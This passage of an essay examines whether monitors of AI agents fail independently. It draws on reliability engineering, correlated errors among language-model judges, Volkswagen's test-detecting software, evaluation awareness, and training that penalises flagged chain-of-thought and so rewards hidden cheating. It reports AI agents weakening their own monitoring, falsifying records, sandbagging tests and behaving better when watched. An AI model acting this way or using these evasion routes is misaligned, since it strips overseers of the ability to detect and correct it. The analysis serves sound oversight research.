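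Inspectors can partly avoid this by listing what is allowed, as Kimpson's monitor does, and treating everything else as suspicious, so they don't have to imagine the forbidden work in advance. This suits a data centre whose owner can declare a few kinds of work, but it works much less well for a coding agent, because almost any command might be part of a legitimate task. To judge a coding agent, a witness still needs the instructions and the transcript, and a person or a model to read them.

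## Whether separate monitors fail separately

Any person or model reading an agent's transcript will miss some misconduct. The usual remedy is to add a second monitor and hope that it catches what the first one missed. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification rely on the same idea. But this works only if the monitors miss different cases. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for one fault that disables several safeguards people had counted as separate.

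### From one in ten thousand to one in a thousand

Suppose two monitors each miss 1 per cent of attacks, and an attack goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the chance that an attack goes unnoticed is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects both. For example, both might read a transcript that the agent has falsified. The *beta-factor model*, which reliability engineers use for such cases, calls this share β. It splits each monitor's miss rate p into a shared part, βp, and a separate part, (1 − β)p. Both monitors miss an attack if the shared cause occurs or if each happens to fail separately:

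P(both miss) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

1. The shared part is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
2. The separate part is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for each monitor.
3. The chance that both fail separately is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
4. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 925.

A shared cause behind only a tenth of the misses has therefore made the pair almost eleven times worse. A third monitor hardly helps if the same cause affects it too:

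| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two monitors miss | Three monitors miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

The formula is simple, but estimating β requires records of many failures. Such records exist for some kinds of machinery and software, though hardly any exist for AI monitors.

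### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some of the best data come from *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so the other versions should outvote a mistake in any one of them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail separately.

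Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a version only after it had passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

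The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, give or take 11 or so, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students probably made the same mistakes separately rather than by copying, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved versions from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The students also largely agreed about which parts of the problem were hardest. Two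 monitors may likewise miss the same attack because it is hard to spot.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of β. When one version failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input just under 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.05 per cent if the versions had failed independently.

### What the critics said

The best-known advocate of N-version programming, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They argued that students working casually on a small problem, without strict rules for development and testing, had not really used N-version programming. In their later study, six teams' programs contained 82 faults before acceptance testing, and only one pair of faults was identical.

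Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They said the 200 tests were only an entry requirement, since the students had already tested their own work. They also argued that the UCLA study's 64-page specification had dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

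Their most important reply was that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote goes wrong whenever most versions fail together. The UCLA study had not reported how often versions failed together. For *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics collected such data from 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the group also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

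Knight and Leveson seem to have won the narrow argument about independence, because their critics never produced data showing that failures were independent. It is less clear how much correlation to expect in a large program written by professionals. Lyu, who had been one of the critics, and his coauthors Cai and Vouk still called the matter debatable in a later paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

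Redundancy still helped. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a vote among three failed on about 40, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one, an improvement of several hundred times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that the method is attracting interest again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Whether the new versions differ as much as the students' did depends on how alike the models are.

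### Language models make many of the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent from guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

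These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at the same time. The second rate matters more for monitors that only decide whether to raise an alarm.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Among 130 models, the overlap rose with ability. They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41). A monitor that resembles the agent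 may therefore make the same mistakes about what is acceptable, although the study covers knowledge questions and shows only a correlation.

Work from 2026 looks more directly at groups of models that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as k correlated ones:

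effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more similar judges would never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across the three datasets, so ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation.

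Stronger models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to the same 400 questions. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a second set of questions, about safety, their average accuracy fell to 71 per cent and the correlation was 0.60.

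### How far this carries over to monitoring

For rare misses, correlation plays nearly the same role as β. If two monitors have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 1 per cent and ρ at 0.1, this gives 0.00109, almost the same as the beta-factor result. With ρ at 0.56, it gives about 1 in 177, so the second monitor would cut the number of missed attacks by less than half.

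The 1 in 177 figure is not a forecast for monitors. The judges in these studies had to pick an answer, whereas a monitor can raise an alarm whenever it is unsure. The judges' errors also include the equivalent of false alarms, which may overlap more or less than misses do. The judges read short texts, while a monitor may have to find one bad action among thousands of harmless ones. The biggest difference is that nobody chose the questions to fool every judge at once. An agent trying to avoid detection would look for actions that all its monitors miss, so an ordinary test could greatly understate how much their misses overlap.

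In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task closer to what monitors do. They asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions such as changing code and using email. A model rated an action either just after taking it or when shown the same action in a new conversation.

In a new conversation, the model would have ranked a working piece of code above a faulty one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 89 per cent when it rated its code in the same response in which it had written it, mainly because it gave faulty code higher ratings. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just disclosed them itself.

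The bias depended on the code appearing earlier in the conversation as the model's own work. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was also much weaker, or absent, when another author had actually written the code, so developers who test a monitor on ready-made examples could overestimate how well it will judge its own actions. Starting a new conversation is easy and removes most of the bias, which fits Sion and April's result for a verifier with a fresh context, but it doesn't remove errors that the model would make in any conversation.

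### Who checks the agent in published designs

Agent designers rarely explain how independent their checks are. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) searched 46 research papers and 17 other public documents about AI agents for a checker that was separate from the part of the system that acts, or that used meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model a second time did not automatically qualify.

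Four of the 63 documents clearly described an independent checker. Another 36 described one partly, usually by mentioning tests, critics or reviewers without explaining what evidence they used. By contrast, 37 clearly described how the system recorded an agent's actions.

More than four of the systems may have had independent checks, because Shi and DiFranzo measured only what the documents show, and some of the papers were about other things. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and one person did most of the classification, with no second coder to check its consistency. Still, outsiders can't estimate β for a design when its documents don't show what the monitors have in common.

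### When the backup network went down too

Even people who plan carefully for failure can overlook a shared dependency. On October 4, 2021, Facebook's services went offline for about six hours. Facebook (2021) explained that a command meant to measure spare capacity on its main network had instead disconnected all its data centres from each other. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug let it through.

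The servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook were still working, but a safety rule made them withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres. All of them withdrew, which also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate.

Facebook had an out-of-band network for emergencies, but that was down as well. The company didn't explain why in its account of the outage. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook regularly practised for major failures by taking a service, data centre or whole region offline, but had never simulated the loss of the entire main network.

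Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming that the audit tool could be a single point of failure. The out-of-band network seems the more useful warning for designers of AI monitors, because a backup path was the right idea. A recorder on its own machine might still depend on the same address servers, login system or power supply as the agent it watches. The people who respond to its alerts might need the network that has just failed. A diagram can easily omit these dependencies, but engineers can look for them by switching off the main system and checking whether the monitor still works and staff can still reach it.

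### What makes monitors fail separately

Some of the easiest changes do very little. The table shows what researchers found when they varied how models read the same evidence.

| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Use a different style of prompt | No measurable difference in error correlation on the main test (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Add a second copy of a model, trained from a different random start | 0.11 more effective judges (Hossain and colleagues) |
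| Use a strong model from another company | Error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 between strong models from one company (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Count the votes in a cleverer way | At most 11% of the gap to independent voting closed (Kohli) |
| Add five weaker, openly available models to six strong ones | Effective judges up from 1.9 to 3.8 (Hossain and colleagues) |

The last change helped because strong and weak models had an error correlation of only 0.07, but the weaker models made many more mistakes. By majority vote, the mixed group was right 91.5 per cent of the time. That was slightly better than the six strong models at 90 per cent but worse than GPT, Claude and Grok alone at 93.3 per cent. In monitoring, where one alarm may be enough to start a review, a weak but different model might be more useful than in a vote, though its false alarms would take up staff time.

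Giving monitors different evidence should help more than using different models, because no choice of model can correct a transcript that was false before the monitors read it. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this to panels of fact-checking models. When the panel accepts a claim but the risk of a shared error is high, the system checks the claim against outside evidence.

Adding a crude monitor can catch more attacks than adding a good one that shares the first monitor's weaknesses. Suppose a transcript reader misses 1 per cent of attacks and a network tap misses 20 per cent, for unrelated reasons. Together they miss 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. If the second monitor were instead an equally good transcript reader, and β, the share of each reader's misses that come from a shared cause, were 50 per cent, the pair would miss 1 in 199. As a rule of thumb, the crude monitor is the better choice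 if its own miss rate is below β. This calculation depends on the two monitors' misses being unrelated, and an agent that knew about both might look for an attack that sends nothing over the network and looks harmless in the transcript.

Different methods help when they fail for different reasons. An agent's excuses might sway a language model, but they won't affect a program that checks whether an account still has its permissions. But Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight versions of a program in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. Test designers may overlook the same things as programmers.

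There is less evidence about *different operators*. Separate staff, managers and budgets, the kinds of independence in the IEEE standard, protect against one manager's bad decision or one stolen password. In July 2026, Hugging Face's own monitoring caught an attack that earlier warnings inside OpenAI had not prevented, but a single case doesn't give a figure for β. Students at separate institutions in Virginia and California still made the same mistakes in geometry. An outside organisation may also use the developer's own model to read the transcripts, as METR and Redwood did, and the readings they described were credulous.

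Developers could measure β for their own monitors by running them on the same planted attacks. If each of two monitors misses 1 per cent of attacks, each would miss about 100 out of 10,000. Both would miss about eleven of the same attacks if β is 10 per cent, compared with about one if the monitors fail independently. Each monitor's detection rate would be the same in both cases, so developers would have to compare the lists of missed attacks to tell the difference.

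## How a watched system can influence its observers

Planted attacks show how well monitors detect misconduct that people wrote to test them. A real agent may also be able to influence the monitors, even if the developer keeps the record on another machine and gives the monitor its own accounts. Every monitor has to observe something the agent does, and someone then has to act on what it reports, so the agent could influence either step.

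| What the agent influences | How | Case | What narrows the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own conduct under observation | It recognises a test and behaves differently | Volkswagen's diesel cars | Observing ordinary use |
| The interpretation of the record | The monitor reads text that the agent wrote | Coding agents with a model as monitor | Evidence that the agent did not write |
| The monitor itself | It can send the monitor commands or change its settings | The Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers | One-way links and separate accounts |
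| The training that shapes it | Developers turn the monitor's verdict into a reward | OpenAI's penalty for "bad thoughts" | Keeping the monitor out of the reward |

Agents can also falsify the record, as some did in July 2026, and a company can influence a witness through fees and appointments. Conduct comes first in the table because it is the hardest kind of influence to prevent. If an agent behaves well whenever it is watched, the record is accurate but doesn't show how the agent behaves at other times.

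### The cars that passed in the laboratory

American emissions tests run a car on rollers in a laboratory, through a fixed sequence of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. The engineers fitted three cars with a portable instrument that analysed the exhaust during the drive, and drove them on five routes in California that included highways, city streets and mountain roads. A state laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers.

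Their report calls the cars A, B and C. CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, later identified them in slides. The relevant pollutant was nitrogen oxides, with a legal limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
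| BMW X5 | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except for about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

On the road, the Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it had in the laboratory. The engineers had ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The engines were already warm on the road, whereas the laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions. The team had also run the portable instrument alongside the laboratory's equipment to compare their readings.

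The Passat then travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but met it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so the car could run cleanly outside a laboratory. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the cause and warned against generalising from three cars.

The cause was software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned its full emissions controls on only then, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency, which regulates pollution in the United States, issued a notice of violation on September 18, 2015, sixteen months after the university's report. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the road tests raised the questions that led regulators to the software.

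The laboratory's instruments were accurate and the car could not alter their readings, but its software could detect when it was in a laboratory. The portable instrument succeeded because it measured emissions during ordinary driving, when the software did not switch the emissions controls on. This required neither knowledge of how the software worked nor greater precision than the laboratory's. The testing was also cheap. CAFEE had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

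### Tests that a model can recognise

Volkswagen had to install software to recognise the test. Language models seem to pick up the ability without anyone intending it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is equivalent to how often it would rate the test as more test-like when given one transcript of each kind. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The weakest models scored 76 per cent and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 89 per cent. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

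These scores partly reflect the models' ability to recognise style. Differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. They measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do so might never think about it unprompted, or might think about it and behave as usual.

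Researchers disagree about how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies that suggest caution. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were in a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

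A newer model seems to cheat less when told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it, so a test labelled as a benchmark would have understated its cheating almost fivefold. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason not to rely on older findings that models ignore what they notice.

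Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model could then "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also thinks models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would make gaps in coverage more dangerous.

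### A road test for models

OpenAI has made a comparison much like the one between the laboratory and the road. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real work with Codex.

All six models did *worse* in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real runs.

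The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Developers can correct for evaluation awareness only if they know whether it raises or lowers scores. A developer who assumed that models always behave better under observation, and marked these scores down, would have made them less accurate.

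Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. The comparison is also harder for an outsider to repeat than buying a Jetta and driving it, because only the developer has records of what its models do in ordinary work. An outsider can pay to use a released model and watch it do real jobs. This is worth doing, but it would not cover the unreleased models that developers use themselves.

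Making tests more realistic helps for a while. OpenAI found that models could recognize simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools gave inconsistent answers, and that a test that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its internal activity so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues did this successfully, though they already knew how the model's behavior differed in tests because they had trained it that way.

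OpenAI also gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that were in their way, and fabricated records without telling the user. OpenAI acknowledges that such searches do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Sometimes an evaluator can only decline to reach a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. Refusing was better than issuing a clean report. A vehicle laboratory in 2014 had no such warning, because the Jetta it tested produced no written reasoning.

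### When the monitor reads the agent's own words

Even if the agent behaves as it normally would and the record is complete, an observer still has to interpret that record, and much of it is text the agent wrote. The AI analysts that read the July transcripts, for example, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in commercially available coding agents. Ring 0 is the processor level at which an operating system runs with full privileges, and they argue that today's agents work in much the same way, with all of the user's authority and few internal barriers. They looked in agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 were present in essentially the same form, and 65, mostly protections, were missing.

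Documents can't always show whether a protection works, so the team ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. In 16 cases the result matched the analysis, in seven it made the description more precise, and in two the team changed its verdict. The experiments also showed that the products attached checks to particular tools rather than to everything the agent did, so an action blocked in one tool could still go ahead. This violates Anderson's "always invoked" condition.

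Two of the products can use a language model as a monitor that approves or refuses actions. The team first broke the connection to the monitor in five ways, for instance by returning an empty or garbled reply. Both products blocked the action under every fault, though only after one to three minutes of retries. One monitor approved all 30 harmless requests it received, and the other approved 14 of 15.

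The monitors ran outside the agent and failed safely, but both still read the action text the agent gave them, and one also read the agent's justification for the action. Li and colleagues conclude that placing a check outside the model is "necessary but not sufficient", since the check also has to cover every path, and a monitor that is itself a model takes in text the agent controls.

The team chose not to try to get a harmful action approved, so the experiments show that the agent can address its monitor, but not how often it could persuade it. The experiments also used a single model and specific product versions, and most results come from a handful of runs.

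Withholding the agent's justification from the monitor would reduce the agent's influence over it, but the agent's reasoning is often the clearest sign that something is wrong. A developer could instead use two monitors, one that sees only the actions and their results and another that also sees the reasons. A person would then review the cases in which the reasons had made an action seem more acceptable. The *Ring-0* experiments did not test this arrangement, which would require twice as much reading.

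Misleading text can also come from sources other than the model. In one product, the command for stopping a task reported success in every run while the process kept running. Nobody had designed the message to deceive, but anyone who relied on it would have believed the agent had stopped working. Lu's separate check after shutdown would have caught this if it inspected the processes and ignored the message.

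### When the agent can reach the monitor

A monitor may also be a machine that accepts commands. Industrial plants have safety controllers, which watch readings such as temperature and pressure and shut the process down if a reading becomes dangerous. These controllers are separate from the computers that run the plant, so that a fault in those computers doesn't disable the protection.

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were separate devices, but the attackers could reach them over the plant's network. Some of the controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. If the attackers had made fewer mistakes, the plant might have kept running with safety equipment that they controlled.

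The plant's builders had bought separate hardware, which would have looked like an independent safeguard on a diagram. But if engineers can update a device over a network, anyone who gets into that network can reach it. A witness is easier to isolate than a safety controller, which has to act on the plant and let engineers change its settings. A witness only has to receive data, and a one-way link is enough for that.

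Human attackers were behind Triton, but AI agents have now done something similar from the inside. Help Net Security reported that two of OpenAI's agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine engineering work. They didn't have to break in, because that work already gave them access to the software that contained the monitoring.

### When a verdict becomes a reward

The last route works even if an agent never learns that a monitor exists. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earned a high reward, so if developers lower the reward each time a monitor raises an alarm, training will strengthen whatever avoids alarms. That could be good behaviour or misconduct the monitor fails to detect.

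Take a coding task in which honest work passes the tests 20 per cent of the time and cheating always does. A pass earns a reward of 1, and a flag from the monitor reduces the reward to zero. The monitor reads the chain of thought, so it catches most of the cheating that the model plans in writing and much less of the rest. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the model does | Monitor flags it | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
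|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 30% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Training without the penalty encourages cheating but gives the model no incentive to hide it, so the monitor can still detect it. Adding the penalty makes silent cheating the most rewarded strategy. The penalty would produce honest work only if the monitor caught more than 80 per cent of silent cheating, because the average reward for cheating would then fall below 0.20. A monitor that good might be safe to train against, but developers would have to know its detection rate for the kind of cheating it catches least often, and that rate could fall as training continued.

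In the 2025 research in which it argued for reading the chain of thought, OpenAI also trained a model on coding tasks and penalised "bad thoughts", meaning reasoning that the monitor flagged as an intention to cheat. The penalty stopped some of the cheating, but the model mostly learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating without the monitor detecting it. OpenAI therefore advised developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. In 2026, it hides the chain of thought from the graders that assign rewards, so that they cannot reward a model for leaving something out.

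Hiding the text removes the direct pressure, but a slower form remains if developers train several versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms. They are then again selecting for whatever the monitor doesn't flag. They could reduce this pressure by keeping one monitor in reserve and never using its results to choose between versions, though managers might find it hard to ignore a warning from that monitor just before a release.

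Evaluation awareness can also complicate training against misconduct. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that trained models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking instructions. The rate of such actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

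A model can also become more aware of oversight when nobody is training it against a monitor. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, which it calls metagaming. This reasoning emerged in o3 during ordinary reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities. This makes sense because a model whose reward depends on a grader benefits from thinking about the grader. Keeping monitors out of the reward protects those monitors, but models will probably still learn to think about whoever is judging them.

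### What a learner can know when its rewards may be false

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically when the truth can be recovered from reports that the watched system can influence. In one of their examples, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to get a high score by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, even though it lost every race.

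In their model, the agent moves between *states*, such as the lagoon or the finishing line. Each state has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which is what the agent receives. Both lie between 0 and 1. A state is corrupt if the two differ. The agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

Their first theorem is that if any true rewards and any kind of corruption are possible, no agent can do well in the worst case. Its regret will be at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof compares two worlds. In the first, the observed rewards are all genuine. In the second, every true reward is reversed, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2, and the corruption reverses it back. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards per step in the two worlds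 always add up to 1, so if it earns 0.8 in the first, it earns 0.2 in the second.

Real designers usually know more than that. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that certain states are safe, that at most q of the others are corrupt, and that the agent can move around freely and find plenty of good states. Even then, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one can lose almost all the reward it could have earned. If q is at least two and n states are not known to be safe, its average regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for a hundred such states. The agent learns about each state only by being in it, so when a corrupt state shows a high reward, the only evidence about that state comes from the state itself.

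The results change if the agent can learn about a state while it is somewhere else, for instance because a person occasionally gives it a careful assessment of another situation. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if the following conditions hold:

1. The agent can get from any state to any other.
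2. Reports received in a safe state are always true.
3. At most q of the other states are corrupt, and reports received in the rest are true.
4. For every state, the agent can receive reports about it either in at least one safe state or in more than 2q states.

The last condition works by majority vote. Suppose at most q = 2 places are corrupt, and the agent receives reports about the lagoon in 2q + 1 = 5 places. If the lagoon's true reward is 0, then at worst the two corrupt places report 1 and the other three report 0, so the majority is right. In general, at most q of the 2q + 1 reports are false, so at least q + 1 are true. With four places, the vote could be two against two, and the agent could not tell which pair was right.

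Fewer reports are sometimes enough. Any q + 1 reports that agree must include a true one, so if q is 1 and the first two reports match, the agent can stop there. The third is necessary only when the first two differ. (The co-signers of a public log need a larger majority because a dishonest one can show different histories to different readers. Here, one learner collects all the reports.)

The same reasoning applies to people trying to learn what an agent did. The most practical consequence is that one safe source can replace any number of doubtful ones. If people can be sure that nothing can tamper with a tap on a cable, they don't need a vote among monitors to learn what crossed the cable. Without such a source, they need more than 2q monitors, and they have to know q.

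Common-cause failures make q difficult to estimate. If five models read the same falsified transcript, they can all reach the same wrong verdict, so for this purpose they count as one source. Five models trained against the same penalty could also share a blind spot.

The theorem also assumes that the truth stays the same while the observers look at it. Volkswagen's cars broke that assumption. If regulators had put a hundred instruments in the laboratory, all of them would have correctly shown that the Jetta met the limit, because the car was clean at the time. More instruments would have helped only if at least one had measured the car on the road.

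## Who pays the witness and who chooses it

A research organisation hired the engineers who measured Volkswagen's cars on the road, so Volkswagen couldn't replace them with a more lenient team or cut their budget. AI developers have more control over their evaluators. They decide which ones get access to their systems, and they pay some of them.

Companies in many industries hire their own auditors, and critics have long suspected that this makes auditors lenient. This is hard to test because outsiders usually see only the auditor's figures and not the true ones, but an experiment in India obtained both.

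### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of plants that are likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

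But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 for the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

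1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

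Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect to be checked. This let the researchers measure how often those auditors filed false reports.

Its auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, and placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 59 per cent of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Under the new system, this share was about 5 per cent.

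In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them. So even if more honest auditors were keener to join the new system, that doesn't explain the result.

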